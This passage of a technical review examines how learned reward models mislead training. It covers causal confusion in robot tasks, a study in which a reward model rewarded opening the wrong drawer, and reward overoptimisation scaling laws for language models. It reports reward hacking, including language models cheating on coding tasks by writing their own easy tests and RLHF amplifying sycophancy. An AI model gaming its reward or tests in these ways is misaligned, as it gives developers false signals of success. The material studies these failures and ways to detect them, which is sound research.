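This correlation between proxy and true reward compares attempts by a single policy, and those attempts may differ mostly by luck. In a simulated epidemic, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. A mild outbreak would presumably improve both rewards, so they would correlate positively. But larger policies learned to impose restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, which raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward.

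The correlation was still informative. The most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking, and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

*Correlated Proxies* gives a formula for how much protection a correlation offers. Let r be the correlation between the proxy R̃ and the true reward R on the behaviour of a base policy π_b, and let σ be each reward's standard deviation there. Then for any other policy π,

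$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_b)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_b)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_b})}\right)$$

The true reward is guaranteed to improve if the proxy's improvement is larger than the square-root term, which grows as the policy moves away from the base. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the true reward may fall.

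In the thousand-behaviour example, the correlation is about 0.98, but χ² reaches 999. The square-root term is then about 6.8, while the learned reward has improved by only 5.1 standard deviations.

### Learning the wrong cause

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested whether learned rewards fail in this way even with plenty of data. Causal confusion means mistaking something that merely accompanies good behaviour for what makes it good.

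The experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 recordings of widely varying quality.
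2. A program compared every pair by true reward, producing 52,326 comparisons.
3. They trained a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and tested it on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other recordings.
4. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps with three random seeds.

The last two columns show the total learned reward that each policy earned.

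| Task | Test comparisons ranked correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the first policy | Learned reward of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the training algorithm. The feeding policy was also worse than its success rate suggests. The true reward accounts for spilled food and force on the person, and under it the policy scored −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward.

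In the Feeding task, most recordings show the spoon approaching from in front of the face. Along that path, the spoon's distance to the mouth and its signed position relative to the mouth both decrease, so a reward based on either ranks the recordings well. The reward model relied on the signed position, which keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

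In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach. But joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the data, and the model had learned to reward it slightly. The arm spun faster than it did in the recordings, so this part of its reward became large.

### What made the confusion worse

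Tien and colleagues then varied the reward model's inputs, size and labels. Several of the changes harmed the policy without lowering test accuracy.

**Irrelevant inputs.** Reacher's true reward does not depend on joint angles or joint speeds. Removing more of these inputs from the reward model led to better policies. This did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward uses.

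A learned reward can train a bad policy when the reward model's observations are incomplete. When the Feeding reward model could not observe what happened to the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot could do the task without this information, but the reward model needed it to learn the reward.

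Larger reward networks did not reliably train better policies. Tien and colleagues compared two network sizes by the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, where lower is better. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the recorded trajectories (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the behaviour that appeared during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

**Noisy labels.** They also simulated a person who sometimes picks the worse of two attempts, usually when the two are about equally good. Where they counted the mistakes, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. In Feeding, the reward learned from these labels was closer to the true reward on the recordings than one learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). An engineer who used the recordings to choose between the two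 reward models would therefore have picked the one that was less accurate during training.

A reward model can fail even when its inputs contain the necessary information, if that information is in the wrong form. In Itch Scratching, the model received all the measurements needed to determine whether the robot had scratched the spot, such as contact position and force. It still failed to learn this, even with more data and a larger network. Adding one input that directly indicated a successful scratch greatly improved the policy.

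The test recordings did expose the fault caused by a missing input. The reward model's EPIC distance was 0.684 when the food was hidden from it, compared with 0.165 with full observations. A missing input makes the model wrong even about familiar behaviour, whereas a misleading correlation may hold throughout the recordings and so go undetected.

More data helped only in some tasks. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. The problem also mostly disappeared on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends mainly on forward speed. With the largest dataset, the learned reward correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward higher.

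These reward models were small networks that learned each task from scratch, using only simulated comparisons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that giving the model the reason for each preference substantially reduces the confusion.

### Upward errors in recent robot reward models

Large pretrained models may avoid some of these simple mistakes, but they make others. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three reward models for robots: ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Dopamine, a fine-tuned vision-language model. It compared the models' rankings of real robot attempts from RoboArena with human scores.

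On pick-and-place tasks, the models ordered 72–77% of pairs as people did. Agreement fell to the low-to-mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%.

The errors tended to be overestimates. In one recording, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some outside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising during the spill. In another, the robot has to put down a lid without touching a bowl, but it knocks the bowl and all three models still give high scores. Training a policy on these scores would reinforce such mistakes.

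Tian and colleagues scored existing recordings, so their test does not show what a policy would have learned. They also trained their version of ReWiND only on the public Open X-Embodiment collection. The original ReWiND ranked rollouts well only when its training data included demonstrations from the test simulator, so a version trained on demonstrations from the test environment might have done better.

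### The best ranker did not train the best policy

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, compared ranking and policy results for six reward models. In their simulated task, an agent pushes three blocks into a goal zone. They trained the reward models on videos of agents with three different body shapes, then used each reward to train an agent with a fourth shape.

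The original method, XIRL, learns to match corresponding moments in different videos of the task. Its reward is higher the closer the current image is to the finished state, measured in the features it has learned. The other methods were:

- XIRL mixed, the same method trained on attempts of varying quality instead of successes only
- XIRL-Buckets, which first sorts these attempts into 18 groups by quality and matches moments only within a group
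- X-RLHF, which learns a reward from 5,000 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula
- XTriplets, which learns image features from rankings of three attempts
- a classifier that estimates whether an image shows the finished task

Mattson and colleagues tested each reward's ranking on 400 attempts by the fourth agent, and averaged the policy results over five seeds.

| Reward model | Kendall's tau | Pairs ranked correctly | Resulting policy |
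|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 85% | Second best |
| XIRL | 0.78 | 84% | Best, reliably pushing in all three blocks |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| XIRL mixed | 0.61 | 75% | Worst, getting no block near the zone |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | Slightly behind X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |

They suggest that a reward can rank whole attempts well while misjudging a small but critical set of situations. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the behavior of the agent trained with X-RLHF. The agent tried to push as many blocks as possible into the zone at once, and the reward gave it little incentive to continue after the second block. A shortage of examples was probably not the cause, because the data contained equal numbers of attempts for each number of blocks.

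The reversal between X-RLHF and XIRL is weak evidence by itself. Their tau values differ by only 0.02, and XIRL had the advantage of learning from successful demonstrations. XIRL's reward also rose throughout the task, while X-RLHF's jumped only when a block entered the zone. The true reward has the same jumps, and it too trained a worse policy than XIRL, so some of XIRL's advantage may have come from faster learning.

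XIRL mixed ranked attempts better than XIRL-Buckets but trained the worst policy of all. Its reward rose sharply at the end of a failed attempt, probably because the method had learned to match the ends of failed attempts with the ends of successful ones. An agent trained on this reward could score highly without moving a block.

### A reward that works for only one policy

A reward model can also seem better than it is when judged by the policy trained alongside it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) collected up to 6,800 comparisons in stages, each time using new clips from the current policy. This worked well in most of their nine games. They also froze some of the reward models after training and trained new agents on them. According to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the new agents in three games, Hero,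 Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, eventually reached high predicted scores but low actual ones.

While people keep comparing clips of the policy's behaviour, their choices regularly correct the reward model. If the policy starts repeating an overscored behaviour, it appears in the next clips and people rank it lower. Each version of the reward model therefore only has to be accurate about what the policy is doing at the time. A new policy trained on the frozen final version starts with random movements, and nobody corrects the reward model if this policy reaches a behaviour that is scored wrongly.

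In the HalfCheetah experiment described earlier, McKinney and colleagues found that training the original policy for longer made this relearning failure worse. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each model. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the result. When the original policy trained for eight million steps in total, most clips in the comparisons showed good running. When it trained for one million, the clips covered the range from bad to good much more evenly.

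The design of the reward model mattered in a second experiment, where the agent moved through a 20-by-20 grid split into two rooms joined by a narrow gap and earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer one. A single reward network often scored a few outer-room cells higher than any cell in the inner room. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward.

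Averaging the scores of five networks solved the problem, and every new policy did at least as well as the original it was paired with. The networks give similar scores where they have training data, but their mistakes elsewhere differ and partly cancel. If the mistakes were independent, averaging would reduce their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The original policies performed about equally well with one network or five, so their results did not show that the averaged reward was much safer to reuse.

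In an even simpler grid, training the original policy for longer did not harm new policies, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the original policy in such a small grid either finds the best route every time or fails to explore at all, which leaves little room for a gradual decline. All their tasks had simple true rewards, so they caution that the same design choices may not help elsewhere.

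Experiments in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) confirm that freezing a reward model after an initial phase is sometimes harmless. The frozen model was good enough wherever the early data had captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor test environment, the policy hacked the reward and collapsed because the early data had not captured the true reward.

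Language models show both outcomes too. In *Cooper* (2025), training with a fixed reward model lowered a model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was also updated during training, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that one kind of frozen reward trained a language model as steadily as a supervised baseline. Versions with a continuous score improved the model at first, but its performance later declined with every one. The score still depended partly on answer length, and the model's answers became longer or shorter during training, which exploited this dependence.

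## Can task success rise while the policy learns the wrong behaviour?

In most of the failures described so far, true performance eventually fell while the learned reward kept rising, so measuring true success would have revealed the problem. Luo and colleagues found a case where this check fails. They trained robot policies on learned rewards, then used the simulator's record of object positions to determine what each policy had done. Task success and one specific mistake both increased by about the same amount.

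### Two tasks with a tempting mistake

In the drawer task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and Luo and colleagues call a failed attempt a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls that drawer more than 20 mm further out. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A wrong-object failure here means that the robot instead puts a decoy cube on the block, which is either blue or a slightly different red. In most of the remaining failures, the robot achieves very little.

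The robot's policy is a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of arm movements. Reinforcement learning requires calculating the probability of the movements the policy chose, which is hard to do for the whole process at once. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) treats each refinement step as a separate decision. Each step adds random noise of a known size, so a simple formula gives that step's probability. Luo and colleagues used this method to train all 252 million weights of the refining network, and one training run took 5,040 attempts.

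They compared two reward models with a control:

- Robometer receives eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded.
- The larger version of RoboReward scores the same frames from 1 to 5, which Luo and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- The control reward, completion, comes from the simulator. In the drawer task it is the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, up to a maximum of 1.

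### What training did to the drawer policy

The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows how many percentage points each reward added, averaged over five training runs for the Robometer and completion rewards and three for the others.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
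| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger version | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer, task success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. An engineer who tracked only success would conclude that training was working.

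Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in wrong-object failures. After a repeat brought the total to eight runs per reward, every Robometer run had increased these failures by at least 7.4 points, and no completion run by more than 4.1. The Robometer policies had also moved about as far from the starting policy as the completion policies, so the extra failures were not simply the result of a larger change to the policy.

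These counts leave out successful attempts in which the robot also opened the upper drawer. With these included, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further rose by 15.7 points under Robometer and 5.0 points under completion.

In the bowl experiment described earlier, Robometer used the published recipe and reported no false successes. On recordings of the drawer task, the same success threshold accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures. Good success detection on one task is therefore little evidence that it will work on another where a similar object is within reach.

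Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second cabinet layout, starting from a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. This time they matched attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed the other way. Training mostly replaced ineffective attempts with effective ones, but some of those were on the wrong drawer.

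The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm. Luo and colleagues ran policies trained in simulation on the arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition.

| Policy on the real robot | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The rise in success under Robometer is less certain because its interval includes zero. The two policies' success rates are too close to show which one has more wrong-object failures.

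### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common summary of how well a model separates successes from failures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{success}} > r_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{success}} = r_{\text{failure}})$$

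On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When only wrong-object failures were counted, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance.

Both numbers can be correct because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

Here A_all is the AUROC for separating successes from all failures, A_wrong is the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures, and A_other is the AUROC for successes against the remaining failures. The weight w is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so w is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the others, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914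 = 0.850. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Something close to that happened on the second layout, where Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures above successes. Across nearly 21,000 attempts by the starting policy and policies at various stages of training, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was 0.372, although the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

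Medical researchers know this problem as hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those who did not. The untreated patients were the ones in danger, but they made up only a fifth of the cases.

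Splitting the score by subgroup exposes such weaknesses. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, divide AUROC into contributions from within and between clusters of data, for uses such as credit approval and fraud detection. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares positive examples from outside a subgroup with negative examples from inside it. A similar test for robot rewards would compare successes with wrong-object failures. The neglected subgroup matters more in robot training because the policy can learn to produce more examples of it.

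Luo and colleagues traced Robometer's mistake to the instruction by rescoring recordings of the drawer task with only the text changed. With the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to almost zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", however, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. The larger RoboReward made the same error.

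Robometer's training may explain this. It includes pairs of videos from different tasks, but a model can often tell two tasks apart without identifying which of several similar objects an instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

Papers disagree about how well Robometer uses instructions in general. Liang and colleagues found that it distinguished matching from mismatched instructions better than the models they compared it with. *TOPReward* paired successful videos of 20 tasks with each of the 20 instructions and found that the matching pairs received only 0.149 of Robometer's total score. That share would be 0.05 for a model that ignored the instruction, and it was 0.42 for TOPReward's own method.

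### Which behaviours become more common

The drawer results follow from a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. With π₀ as the starting policy and r(τ) as the score of an attempt τ, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A large β keeps the policy close to its start, and a small one lets it pursue the reward. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another must bring no gain. The quantity r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) therefore has to be the same for every attempt, and rearranging gives

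$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as updating a prior, π₀, on evidence supplied by the reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the single highest-scoring output. The formula also describes the update rule in this report's first drawer example, with 1/β as the number of updates.

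Now group the attempts into outcomes. If outcome c has a share p₀(c) at the start, its share under the new policy is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

When β is large, e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right)$$

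Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if and only if its mean score is higher than the mean score of all the attempts it competes with. A failure can therefore become more common without scoring higher than success.

The next table applies the full formula to the drawer task with β = 0.5. It uses Robometer's mean scores but assumes that all attempts with the same outcome get the same score. The mean over all attempts is 0.32, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures.

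| Outcome | Share at start | Mean score | e^(score/0.5) | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

Success and wrong-object failure both score about twice the average, so both become more common and the other failures become rarer. In the actual training runs, success ended at about 27% and wrong-object failure at about 25%.

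Stronger optimisation eventually helps in this simplified case. As β falls, wrong-object failures continue to become more common until the average score reaches 0.61, the score those failures receive. This happens at a β of about 0.11, when they make up 37% of attempts and successes make up 59%. As β falls further, successes slowly replace them.

Real scores vary within each outcome, and under strong optimisation the highest ones matter most. Luo and colleagues saw this when they froze a drawer policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one run, the selector settled on inputs with very high Robometer scores, but successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same formula predicts this familiar kind of reward hacking, in which true performance falls.

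Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They used reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the condition predicts. They selected among a fixed model's answers, whereas Luo and colleagues tested the condition by training policies.

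### Predictions for the stacking task

Luo and colleagues wrote down predictions for three versions of the stacking task before training on any of them, because a rule that predicts results is more convincing than one that explains them afterwards.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target, and the outcome with the higher average Robometer score becomes more common. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position. With a near-red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so comparing the averages predicted more mistakes in this arrangement and fewer with the cubes swapped.

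The third version put the target first and used a near-red decoy in some attempts and a blue one in others. Robometer gave blue stacks very low scores. The policy chooses a position in much the same way whatever the decoy's colour, so Luo and colleagues pooled the two cases and predicted that the mistakes would not increase.

| Placement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before training | After training |
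|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held, and success rose above 80% in both placements without an increase. Training on the simulator's success signal removed the wrong-object stacks in every placement, including the first.

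The predictions depended on knowing which attempts compete. In the second placement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the average over all attempts was 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawer would have wrongly predicted an increase in decoy stacks. In the third, applying the formula to each decoy colour separately would have wrongly predicted a shift towards the near-red decoy. Luo and colleagues avoided both errors because they had studied how the starting policy chose its cube. It might be harder to identify which attempts compete when the policy is less predictable.

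### Checking a reward before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, which makes it a practical test of a reward model:

1. Run the starting policy on the task.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

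This check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In simulation, object positions can supply the labels automatically. On a real robot, a person has to watch the videos, but only once. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score the starting policy's trials on the real arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials. The check would therefore have flagged the problem there too.

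The check's predictions were right in all nine studies that trained the full policy, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be, because one team ran all nine studies on only two tasks, and two of the studies used a reward designed to pass the check.

The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Luo and colleagues chose β to match the increase in Robometer's score during training, and the formula predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points in the first drawer study. The measured rise was 10.2 points over eight runs. For a classifier trained on labelled attempts, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points. The formula only changes how often existing behaviours occur, so it can't account for the new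 behaviours that training a whole network creates.

Predictions were closer to the measured results when the policy could only choose among the 24 noise inputs. Across 26 combinations of training run and test condition, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. For the drawer runs with Robometer, the measured change correlated at 0.80 with the difference between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean, but at only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

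### Removing the credit for the wrong object

Training more gently does not solve the problem when a reward fails the check. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had already risen slightly after a quarter of the training, and they kept rising as task success rose. Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction made the ranking worse because Robometer confuses the two drawers.

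Re-rendering the frames before scoring them worked much better. After each attempt, the simulator redraws the eight frames with every object that the instruction does not name in its original position, leaving the robot and the named object unchanged. Robometer then scores the new frames, in which the upper drawer never appears to move. The mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

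Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training on completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had increased wrong-object failures, they fell from 20% to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

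Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. The starting policy had moved another drawer more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes, and training under the rule cut successes to 25.

The re-rendered reward requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, although the finished policy can run on a real robot. Re-rendering also hides harmful movements as well as harmless ones. If the robot knocked over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the glass would appear upright in the frames that Robometer scored.

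### Failures that nobody has named

The check only compares the scores of outcomes that someone has already defined. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the wrong drawer and the wrong cube, but an engineer with a new task may not know what to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find neglected subgroups: listing them in advance, inspecting a model's errors for patterns, and having an algorithm cluster similar cases. On the chest X-rays, clustering produced one group in which 17% of patients had drains and another in which 84% did, but on a set of bone and joint X-rays it separated the known subgroups poorly. For robots, it would be sensible to start by reviewing the highest-scoring failures, since those are the most likely to become more common.

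Rare failures are harder to catch. The one-in-a-thousand behaviour from the earlier example would have a 60% chance of not appearing in 512 attempts.

The check also doesn't indicate how soon a problem will become serious. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied language models that learned to cheat on coding problems, for instance by writing their own easy tests. They measured when cheating first reached at least half of a model's attempts. A model that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point, and the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing. Successful cheating received the same reward as a correct solution, so comparing mean scores would have flagged every version of the training without showing which was safer.

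Deng and colleagues instead built a simulator of how cheating spreads during training. After being fitted to ten runs of a small model, it predicted when cheating would typically begin in a larger model under eight new training setups, with a relative error of 11.3%. Four problem orders chosen using the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. The simulator requires several completed training runs, unlike the check by Luo and colleagues, which requires none.

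## Does reward-model accuracy predict the results of language-model training?

Developers of language models usually test a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair already ranked by people or an automatic check. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. Accuracy predicts fairly well how a reward model will do at picking the best of several finished answers, but it is a much less reliable predictor of how good a language model trained on its reward will be.

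In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top-scored one. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores to change its weights, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both shift the answers away from those the original model would give. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model measures this shift. For best-of-N, it is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. In reinforcement learning, it depends on how long and how hard the developer trains the model.

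### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this divergence grows. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each smaller model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the ground-truth reward. Most later experiments on this question copy this design.

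The ground-truth reward first rose and then fell as optimisation against the small model continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so doubling β halves both. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 answers per prompt, and the whole gain would be lost at about 200 billion.

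Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If so, held-out error would be a good guide to robustness. But these reward models shared one design and one source of labels, much like the checkpoints behind the robot correlation of 0.83.

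*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula fit the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

The second extension concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

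$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Comparisons give information about only a limited number of answers, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows very slowly with m. Optimising far beyond log M therefore adds no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The square root of log M accounted for about 95–99% of the variation in peak true reward. This square root grows by only 40% across that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they did not test whether the rule holds when the policy itself is trained.

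### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested accuracy directly. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the ground truth while the other nine served as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated how much of the possible gain the learned reward delivered:

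$$\frac{J_G(\pi_{\text{learned}}) - J_G(\pi_0)}{J_G(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J_G(\pi_0)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are optimised for the learned reward and for the ground truth. A value of 1 means that optimising for the learned reward worked as well as optimising for the ground truth.

The Spearman correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The design should have favoured a strong correlation, since the ten models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong.

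The strength of the correlation depended on the test pairs.

| Test pairs | Correlation for best-of-N | Correlation for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Answers from the starting policy | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Answers from another model, Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

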